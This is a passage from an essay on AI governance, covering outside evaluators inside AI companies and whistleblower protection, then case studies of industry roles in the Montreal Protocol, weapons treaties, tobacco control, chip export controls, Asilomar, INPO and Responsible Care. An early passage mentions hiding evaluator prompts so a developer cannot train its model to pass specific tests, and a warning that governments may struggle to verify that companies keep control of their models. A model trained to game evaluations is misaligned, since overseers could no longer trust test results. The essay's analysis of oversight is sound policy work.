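California's law comes closer to covering internal use. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This gives the state valuable information about what a company believes, but not about dangers the company hasn't looked for.

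From January 2028, Illinois will require audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An auditor will still need detailed information that the public can't see. Secrecy can also protect the auditor. MINT Research describes a pilot in which Google can't see the prompts that an outside evaluator uses to test its model. This prevents Google from training the model to pass those particular prompts, and it lets a government run sensitive tests without disclosing what it is worried about.

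The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. Its sponsors are Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and OpenAI supports it. Guaranteed access to internal messages and private interviews would resolve much of what OpenAI's critics complain about, but if the bill left the scope of each assessment to negotiation, the argument between Meinke and Chen could recur.

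Another objection is that outside testers can't change what companies do unless other tools back them up. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, argues this in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Even a perfect test of GPT-5.5 by the British institute, for example, would not have obliged OpenAI to delay the release.

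### Protecting people who speak up

Document requests work best when officials already suspect a problem, and employees are often the people who can alert them to it. California forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

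California's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have to rely on more general laws. It also mainly covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people with responsibility inside the company, so an employee who tells an embedded assessor from METR or Apollo about a problem may get no protection.

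The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that gap is serious. Mowshowitz writes that the company ostensibly fired the three researchers for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He doesn't claim to know whether this was justified, and OpenAI may have had a good reason. But an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs this way will probably hesitate to tell an assessor anything that isn't on an approved list. Extending whistleblower protection to conversations with official assessors would have little downside, and regulators might learn more from it than from another round of document requests.

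### Whose willingness matters

A government can compel a company to hand over existing models and records, including unreleased models, test results, logs, incident reports and written training plans, and it can send inspectors to check security. To do this, it needs jurisdiction over the company and experts who can tell when something is missing, but it doesn't need the chief executive's goodwill. These powers are still mostly untested against AI companies that resist, because the laws are so new.

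Outsiders can learn some things only from employees, such as which risks worry them, which tests they distrust and whether colleagues follow the written procedures. A legal order can't make someone volunteer a vague suspicion. But employees may be willing to talk even when their leaders would prefer that they didn't, so it is most important that they can do so safely.

Leaders' consent matters most where no law applies. The British institute tested Astra because OpenAI agreed, and METR's staff have desks at Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. Leaders also know their own intentions, such as whether they would delay a valuable model if a test went badly. They can also speed up access after an incident, when a legal demand could take weeks. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments may soon find it hard to verify companies' claims that they can keep control of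 their models. Until legislatures provide that access, governments need executives to cooperate.

Even that willingness came partly from outside pressure. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for admitting assessors voluntarily. ITPro argues that political pressure forced the decision, since the announcement followed the Hugging Face attack and the White House accord, in which the companies had promised outside evaluation. No law required the programme, but OpenAI might not have started it without the attack and the accord.

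Even if regulators need the builders' knowledge, none of these cases shows that the builders must help write the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied information without getting a vote on any statute in return, but they did get a large say in the terms of their own examination. OpenAI decided which employees Apollo could speak to and which of Transluce's requests to grant. That power is closer to a veto than to supplying information. A government that relies on voluntary access gives companies this power whether or not it lets them help draft its laws.

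## Can rules work when the industry opposes them?

A government that knows what a company is doing may still be unable to make it stop. If Leamer and Chilukuri are right, rules officials write without the industry should fail more often than rules it helped shape. Five attempts to control dangerous products provide a rough test of this. Companies came to support the controls on ozone-destroying gases and on chemical weapons. They opposed a plan to inspect laboratories for biological weapons, the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, and American limits on selling AI chips to China.

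### DuPont and the ozone layer

For decades manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam because they were cheap and non-toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It then spent much of the next decade arguing that regulation should wait for better research.

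In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year, two DuPont scientists modelled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). That September, DuPont announced that it would support international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe call this the critical moment in the whole controversy. A year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in production by 2000.

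DuPont opposed tighter controls on CFCs until shortly before it decided to stop making them. Greenpeace's hostile case study, *Du Pont*, records that the company told Congress in 1987 that no immediate crisis demanded unilateral American regulation. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators opposing tighter controls. Within three weeks, an international panel of scientists had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont had decided to end CFC production. "A late conversion is better than no conversion at all," the environmental lawyer David Doniger said in the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

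DuPont credited the science for its shift towards supporting limits on CFCs. In a 1986 position statement, it wrote that waiting had seemed safe because ozone loss would be gradual and world CFC production wasn't growing. Production had since begun to grow, so the same reasoning now supported limits.

Maxwell and Briscoe add a commercial explanation. CFCs had earned poor profits since the late 1970s. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and they were hard enough to make that DuPont expected few competitors. Customers wouldn't pay those prices while CFCs were freely available, so a market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. A treaty would also bind DuPont's European rivals, whereas US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American limits on aerosols in the 1970s. Some observers suspected that expiring patents mattered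 too, which DuPont officials denied. Smith (1998) notes that the company gave different audiences different reasons, so its real strategy is hard to establish.

Poor profits can't fully explain why DuPont acted when it did, because they had been poor for years. The newly discovered ozone hole brought a new threat of regulation. By 1986 DuPont's Joe Steed and the director of the industry's lobbying alliance both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont's willingness to take part therefore came partly from the government's power to act without it.

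Once the treaty existed, companies had an official way to contribute. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the treaty's three expert panels, one of which assesses technology and costs. Many engineers on that panel's committees came from companies that made or used CFCs, and they told governments which substitutes worked and how soon they would be ready. On the five-level scale, this was advice. It was influential because, as *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) argues, corporate decisions about technology shaped the rules as well as responding to them. But although DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, governments agreed in 1992 to end nearly all CFC production in rich countries by 1996.

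Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty bans, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The 2026 ozone hole was still the largest in a decade, mainly because of an unusually strong polar vortex. But in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the ozone scientist Paul Newman estimates that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much of these substances as it did in 2000.

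Part of the remaining problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances used as ingredients for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they expected the use to shrink, but it grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Down To Earth reports that the resulting emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years.

Some producers also cheated. All countries were supposed to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, who had measured the air at remote sites, reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had fallen again by 2019 after a crackdown there. DuPont's support could hardly have prevented this, because the cheats were foam makers and their suppliers,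 who had never been part of the bargain.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and subjects civilian factories to inspection, because many ordinary chemicals can easily be made into weapons. Ink makers, for instance, use thiodiglycol, which can be converted into mustard gas in one step. But an inspector who can look anywhere might also learn a company's trade secrets.

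Chemical firms helped governments with this problem. Their trade associations met the negotiators regularly, and several companies hosted trial inspections at working plants. The resulting procedures let a company cover papers or equipment unrelated to the treaty, provided it finds another way to satisfy the inspectors. Firms advised on the whole treaty and came close to drafting the rules for inspecting their plants, but governments made the decisions.

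The chemical industry wanted to protect its secrets and exports, and to avoid any association with poison gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and American producers estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States didn't join. They lobbied for ratification, which the Senate approved in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

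By July 2023 the members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. The companies deserve little credit for that, since the stockpiles belonged to armed forces. In 1985 Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stock, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop production and destroy most of what they held. The industry's cooperation better explains how, before the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors could visit 241 civilian sites each year. Even so, a country can hide chemical weapons by not declaring them. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators concluded that its government used the nerve agent sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

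The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would require laboratories and factories to declare their work and accept visits. American drug companies opposed routine visits through their trade association, PhRMA. They feared that a visitor could learn about a valuable strain or manufacturing process, and wanted inspections only when there was evidence of a violation.

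In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the talks collapsed. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol wouldn't improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheating, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The drug industry had complained about the risk to business secrets, but the doubts about verification reflect a real difference between chemical and biological weapons. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent weighs tonnes, whereas a country can grow large quantities of bacteria from a small vial, in equipment that also makes vaccines. The United States also had secret biodefence work that it didn't want visitors to see.

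The drug companies may therefore not have been decisive, because the government would still have had its security objections if PhRMA had supported the protocol. But negotiators had spent years weakening the visits to satisfy companies and governments, including the American one, which made the protocol easier to dismiss as useless. An industry can help defeat a rule this way even if its objections never persuade the government.

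As of 2026 the treaty still has no inspectors. Its members set up a working group on verification and other measures in 2022 and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and in any case before a review conference due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to verify compliance with the help of AI.

The chemical and biological weapons treaties suggest that industry support matters. The United States accepted inspections of chemical plants in 1997, after the chemical industry had lobbied for them, but refused visits to biological plants in 2001, after the drug industry had lobbied against them. However, a new president had taken office by then, and a ban on biological weapons is harder to verify, which could also explain the difference.

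### Tobacco

Governments adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and it now binds more than 180 countries. Article 5.3 requires them to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests. Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, hold those meetings openly, and refuse any law or policy the industry helped draft. Cigarette makers must comply and supply information, but the treaty keeps them out of drafting and decisions. Hauser wants a similar arrangement for AI companies.

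The tobacco industry wanted weaker rules and has often got them, despite the WHO's tobacco control treaty. Geoffrey Fong, a tobacco researcher at the University of Waterloo, says in Cancer Research UK's *Global smoking rates have fallen since introduction of international tobacco control strategy* (2017) that the industry's influence is an important reason why many countries, especially poorer ones, fall short on tobacco control. The treaty has helped some governments resist the industry. Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's cigarette-pack rules before an international tribunal and lost, and *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* says the treaty was of "paramount importance" in Uruguay's defence.

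Researchers disagree about how much the treaty has reduced smoking. Gravely, Giovino and colleagues (2017), in *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention*, counted how many of five measures each of 126 countries had fully adopted in 2007 and in 2014. The measures were high taxes, smoke-free public places, large picture warnings, a complete advertising ban and help with quitting. Full adoption was a demanding standard that required, for example, tax to make up at least 75% of the price of the most popular cigarettes.

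The average smoking rate in these countries fell from 24.7% in 2005 to 22.2% in 2015. Each additional measure was associated with an extra fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 points after the researchers accounted for region, income and membership of the treaty. The uncertainty range for the lower figure is 0.13 to 1.76 points.

The countries had 31 measures fully in place in 2007 and 131 in 2014, a gain of about 0.8 per country. If each measure caused a fall of 0.94 points, the new ones account for about 0.75 points of the total fall of 2.55. Weaker versions of the same measures may explain some of the rest, along with trends unrelated to the treaty. Governments that care more about smoking may also have adopted more measures and discouraged smoking in other ways.

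Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, asked whether the treaty itself made smoking fall faster. They used data on cigarette consumption from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which account for more than 95% of the cigarettes smoked worldwide. Consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and they found no evidence that it fell faster after 2003. Changing the starting date to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year the treaty became binding on each country made no significant difference.

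The global average hid a difference between rich and poorer countries. By 2013, the average adult in rich countries was smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than Hoffman and colleagues' model predicted, while the average adult in low- and middle-income countries was smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing and lobbying to places with weaker rules. Another possible explanation is that rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable.

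Both studies can be right. A tax or an advertising ban may reduce smoking where a government fully adopts it, while the treaty does too little to make governments adopt it. Gravely and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since by 2014 only one country had all five measures in place and 51 had none. The studies also measure different outcomes. A smoker who cuts down from 20 cigarettes a day to ten lowers consumption but still counts as a smoker.

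A later study is more favourable to the treaty. In *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) compared trends before and after ratification in 170 countries, excluding China. They estimated that after ten years there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than if earlier trends had continued, with a range of 0.4 million to 47.6 million. They found the steepest improvement in low-income countries, while smoking rates in rich countries fell more slowly than before ratification. Hoffman and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern, perhaps partly because they looked at cigarettes smoked by adults of all ages.

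The effect of the treaty itself is therefore uncertain, but the measures it recommends show that governments can impose and keep rules that an industry opposes. Governments needed health officials and researchers to do this, but not the cigarette makers' consent.

### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the US government stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. It could do this even though Nvidia, which designs most of them, objected, because very few companies can design or make such chips. Nvidia then produced weaker versions that fell just inside the limits, and the government tightened the limits in 2023.

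Nvidia was more successful later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world. Nvidia attacked it publicly, and by May the Trump administration had said it wouldn't enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Huang argued that shutting out American chipmakers could benefit their Chinese rivals.

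According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), TechCrunch reported that Huang and Trump brokered the arrangement themselves. If so, Nvidia went from complying with a rule to bargaining over it, without any formal role in making it. But lobbying may not be the only reason for the arrangement. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials had come to worry that a complete freeze was speeding up China's efforts to make its own chips.

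The new policy capped each company's sales to China at half its sales to American customers, required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and imposed a 25% tariff. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,868 chips made by Nvidia and its rival AMD, about a quarter of what the companies had asked for. The Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026) takes these figures from a report by a committee of the US House of Representatives.

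Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips could still rent time on them over the internet, so in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. It now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 760 H200s. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers most exports of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The rule took effect on 19 November, and companies could comment only after that, until January.

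On 17 November, the day after officials released the rule, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s or related chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia gave no reason, but pressure from Congress and resistance from Beijing may both have contributed. A researcher at Georgetown University told TechCrunch that China had already largely refused deliveries, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. American policy still allowed licensed sales of H200s but kept Nvidia's best chips off limits. On 20 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he saw no need for further limits on older chips.

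Developers can also evade the controls. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their makers had trained them on banned Nvidia chips. If that is right, some Chinese developers gained access to the chips through smuggling or foreign data centres. The government could restrict Nvidia's sales without the company's agreement, but it relies on chip sellers to check who their customers are.

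The basic policy has lasted four years and survived a change of president. Its limits have changed repeatedly, sometimes in Nvidia's favour, so it has been much less stable than the ban on CFCs.

### Enforcement

The chip controls are a national law with penalties, while most treaties depend on governments keeping their word. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance generally did what governments intended. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average.

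Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not seem to help. This is discouraging for AI governance, where many proposals rely on companies publishing information about themselves.

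The evidence doesn't prove that adding penalties would make a weak treaty work, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. An average can also hide successes like the Montreal Protocol. Poirier and Hoffman report larger effects when a treaty is signed than when it becomes binding, which suggests that negotiation alone can change behaviour, much as Haas's theory of expert advice would predict.

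Still, differences in enforcement make it harder to draw lessons from the chemical industry. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention both restrict trade with countries that don't join, while the tobacco and biological weapons treaties have nothing comparable. The controls that worked best had both industry support and trade restrictions on non-members, and there are too few cases to tell which mattered more.

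Some of the industry's support may even have come from the cost of opposing the rules. Suppose a chemical company earns $50 million a year from exports that the treaty would cut off if its country stayed out, and expects inspections to cost $5 million. It has good reason to lobby for joining, even if it would have preferred no treaty. American chemical companies faced a choice like this in 1997, and DuPont faced a similar one in 1986, when it expected American rules with or without its help. A government that makes opposition expensive enough may get companies to cooperate without giving them any share in the decision.

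### Is tobacco a fair model?

Some public-health researchers want to copy the tobacco treaty for other unhealthy commodities. Participants in *Complex Interventions for a Complex System* proposed a separate treaty for each one, with its own version of Article 5.3. This approach is harder to apply to AI.

Cigarettes, like landmines, do harm when they work as intended. Health officials can aim to end smoking, and they can raise tobacco taxes without the industry's technical help. A government that wants AI to discover medicines has to keep the useful applications while stopping the dangerous ones, and telling them apart often takes knowledge that the developers have. Cutting off contact with AI companies would therefore hinder regulators much more than cutting off contact with tobacco companies.

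Smoking kills about 7 million people a year, so researchers can also measure whether a tobacco policy reduces deaths. They can't test a policy for preventing an AI catastrophe this way, because no such catastrophe has happened.

Governments also want AI for their economies and armed forces, so their interests partly match the companies'. China's cigarette market shows how that can weaken a rule. State-owned firms sell most of the tobacco there, and Paraje and colleagues found that smoking among people under 25 rose from 10.7% to 13.1% in the ten years after ratification, while in the rest of the world it fell from 12.5% to 11.2%. Other changes in China may have contributed, but a clause meant to protect policy from the industry can't do much when the government owns the industry. American chip policy has a milder version of this conflict, because the 25% tariff brings Washington more revenue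 when more restricted chips reach China.

Article 5.3's rules on lobbying would transfer more easily. Under them, officials can still learn from companies but must limit the contact and disclose it. A government could disclose every meeting between officials and AI executives about a proposed law and refuse drafts written by the companies. It could still require test results and question the engineers who produced them. If such a rule had covered chip policy, the public would know more about what Huang and Trump agreed.

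### Comparing the five cases

Companies' positions on a rule tended to depend on how much they would lose by obeying it. Chemical companies weren't selling nerve gas, and DuPont expected to make money from its substitutes, so neither had to give up much. Drug companies saw only risks in letting visitors into their laboratories. Tobacco companies couldn't switch to a harmless product that would earn as much. Nvidia fought hard for the Chinese market, but by November 2026 it had so many customers elsewhere that its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the new rule wouldn't affect its revenue. The two industries that helped governments most also had little to lose by helping, so their success is weak evidence of what happens when a control threatens a company's main business.

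| Control | Who took part | Industry's highest level | What the industry wanted | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Governments, scientists, chemical makers and users | Advising | First delay, then international limits with a slow transition | Countries phased out nearly 99% of banned substances, despite illicit CFC-11 production | Profitable substitutes, the shock of the ozone hole, trade restrictions |
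| Chemical Weapons Convention | Governments, armed forces, chemical firms | Advising, and close to drafting the inspection procedures | Protection for secrets and exports | Members destroyed all 72,304 declared tonnes, but Syria used sarin after joining | The end of the Cold War, earlier decisions to destroy stockpiles |
| Biological weapons protocol | Governments, scientists, drug companies | Advising | No routine visits | The United States rejected it in 2001, and there are still no inspectors in 2026 | Difficulty of verification, secret biodefence work, a new president |
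| Tobacco convention | Governments, health researchers, campaigners | Supplying information, with unofficial lobbying | Weaker rules | Smoking fell from 24.7% to 22.2% in 126 countries, but global cigarette consumption fell no faster than before | Existing trends, incomes, uneven adoption |
| US chip controls | US officials, Nvidia and other chip companies | Complying at first, later private bargaining | Access to Chinese customers | The government approved 879,868 chips by May 2026, then tightened the rules in November | Few chip suppliers, a change of government, China's own import limits |

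## Can scientists and companies govern themselves without the state?

Governments made or tried to make the rules in all five of those cases, so none shows whether policy leaders are necessary. The test is whether any control that scientists or companies set up for themselves has lasted without support from a regulator, legislator or diplomat.

### The moratorium before Asilomar

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the modified bacterium might escape. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers around the world to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. No law backed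 the request, but there is no well-known case of anyone ignoring it.

Scientists can therefore restrain themselves without the state, at least for the seven months that this moratorium lasted. They gave up little by waiting, because few laboratories could do the experiments and each scientist had good reason to think that rivals were waiting too and that the delay would soon end.

In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. Most were molecular biologists, including some from the Soviet Union, but the organisers also invited a few lawyers and a group of journalists. The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda so that the meeting could concentrate on laboratory safety. This made it easier to reach agreement in four days, but it excluded dangers that depended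 on how people wanted to use the technology, such as the secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union was already setting up.

Many of the biologists disliked the idea of restrictions. One evening the lawyers explained that scientists and their universities could be sued if an experiment hurt someone, which helped change the mood. By the end, most participants had agreed to match containment to each experiment's estimated danger, use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory, and put off the riskiest experiments.

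This was still only advice. NIH, the American funder of medical research, had set up a committee after the 1974 letter, and it met the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 NIH issued the guidelines that the Cambridge citizen board later examined. It made them a condition of its grants, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its federal money. In a related case, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his NIH grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

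Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none, so the controls lasted without a new statute. They still needed a government agency that could withhold money, and NIH filled that role as a regulator. It helped that NIH's senior staff were scientists and that most of the laboratories depended on its grants. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can start controls and write most of the rules, but not that they can maintain them alone.

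### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Scientists who study human gene editing also had a norm against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that this would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. Few people in the field publicly disagreed, but nobody was responsible for checking whether scientists followed the norm.

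In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him not to go ahead, but none warned the public. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the work almost as soon as they heard about it, but the children had already been born.

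Chinese government guidelines from 2003 prohibited this use of embryos but set no clear penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court instead convicted He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and found that they had forged ethics documents. He received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. In 2021 China changed its criminal code to make implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself.

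The norm failed because it worked only if everyone followed it, and one ambitious scientist expected fame for breaking it. Disapproval works best on people who care what their colleagues think and expect to be caught before they get what they want. The state didn't prevent the births either, since the court acted about a year after the twins were born. But it imposed a prison sentence, which the profession couldn't do, and anyone considering the same experiment in China now knows about that sentence.

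### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist (*Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala and colleagues, 2024). Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same set. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria, which could also escape the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In the worst case, they could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them.

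The scientists thought that making such bacteria was at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for it. Some of them made sacrifices themselves, including the article's first author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who stopped working towards a mirror cell.

This warning came much earlier in the technology's development than the one at Asilomar, and very few people yet have careers or investments that depend on mirror bacteria. The main dispute is over where research should stop. Mirror versions of single molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make those molecules cheaper to produce, but it would also remove a major obstacle to making a mirror cell. Researchers who agree that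 nobody should build a mirror cell therefore still disagree about whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome.

Through 2025 funders and governments responded mostly with meetings and recommendations. Charitable money supported conferences in Paris and Manchester, and the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary moratorium. None of this binds laboratories. Refusing grants could work well for now, since making a mirror cell would probably take many people many years, and few sources could pay for it. If the work becomes cheap, the situation will be more like He Jiankui's, when one person with a modest team was enough. The restraint has held so far, but nobody has yet had both the ability and the desire to make a mirror cell.

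### Responsible Care

Companies are more tempted than most scientists to break a private rule, because doing so can save them money every year. In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme it had borrowed from Canada. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, process safety, transport and emergency planning. In the programme's first decade, the association didn't require outside inspectors to check compliance and had no real penalty for members that ignored the codes.

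King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the reports of toxic emissions that American plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering roughly 3,600 plants and 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

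Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After the programme began, its members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox argue that poor performers could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and do little, because neither the public nor the other members could easily tell them from the firms that were trying to improve.

The study measured routine pollution, not the risk of another Bhopal. Two 2013 studies by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that members' plants had about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, but roughly 70% fewer accidents. A possible reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. If so, a voluntary code works better when a company bears some of the harm it causes. An AI developer would also suffer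 from some accidents with its models, but it would bear only a tiny share of the damage from a global catastrophe.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the peer-review body whose adviser now recommends something similar for AI. The title of Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the companies' view that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

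INPO differed from Responsible Care in four ways, and they reinforced one another.

- **Inspection.** About every two years a team that included staff from other companies' plants spent around two weeks at each site. They watched people work instead of relying on the company's own account, so a company couldn't join and do nothing without the others finding out.
- **Peer pressure.** INPO graded each plant and showed the grades to all the chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive with a poor grade had to sit in a room with people whose businesses he was endangering. The grades stayed secret from the public, which probably made plant staff more willing to admit mistakes.
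- **Insurance.** The companies also owned a mutual insurer, which required its members to belong to INPO and took the grades into account when it set premiums. A federal law meanwhile made every reactor's owner contribute to the damages if an accident at someone else's reactor exceeded the normal cover. The contribution can now exceed $100 million per reactor.
- **A regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could fine a plant or shut it down, and INPO could let it know when a company refused to improve.

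At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from other nuclear companies forced out senior executives only because the regulator had shut the plant down. INPO, the industry's own oversight body, had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the regulator, the NRC, ordered the shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board that the company needed a fundamental change of management, and the executives soon left.

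Emergency reactor shutdowns, a rough sign of how well a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The evidence that INPO caused this drop is in one respect weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, because every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its own rules in the same years. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, which both INPO and the NRC had missed.

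AI companies would find INPO hard to copy. In the 1980s most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so their engineers could show each other how to run reactors better without helping a competitor. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn valuable secrets. The electricity companies also had decades of experience with their reactors, while AI developers are still arguing about which measurements matter.

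### The race between AI companies

The two hypothetical developers described earlier, who could each release a model at once or wait for tests, face a prisoner's dilemma. Each is better off releasing at once, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both waited. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a similar account of AI safety by Amanda Askell, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and her colleagues.

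But suppose that a single untested release by either company also exposes both to an expected loss of $5 billion from lawsuits, lost customers or the disaster itself. The table shows company A's result in billions of dollars, with and without that loss. Company B's results are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Profit only | After the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 4 | 4 |
| Only A releases | 7 | 2 |
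| Only B releases | 0 | −5 |
| Both release | 3 | −2 |

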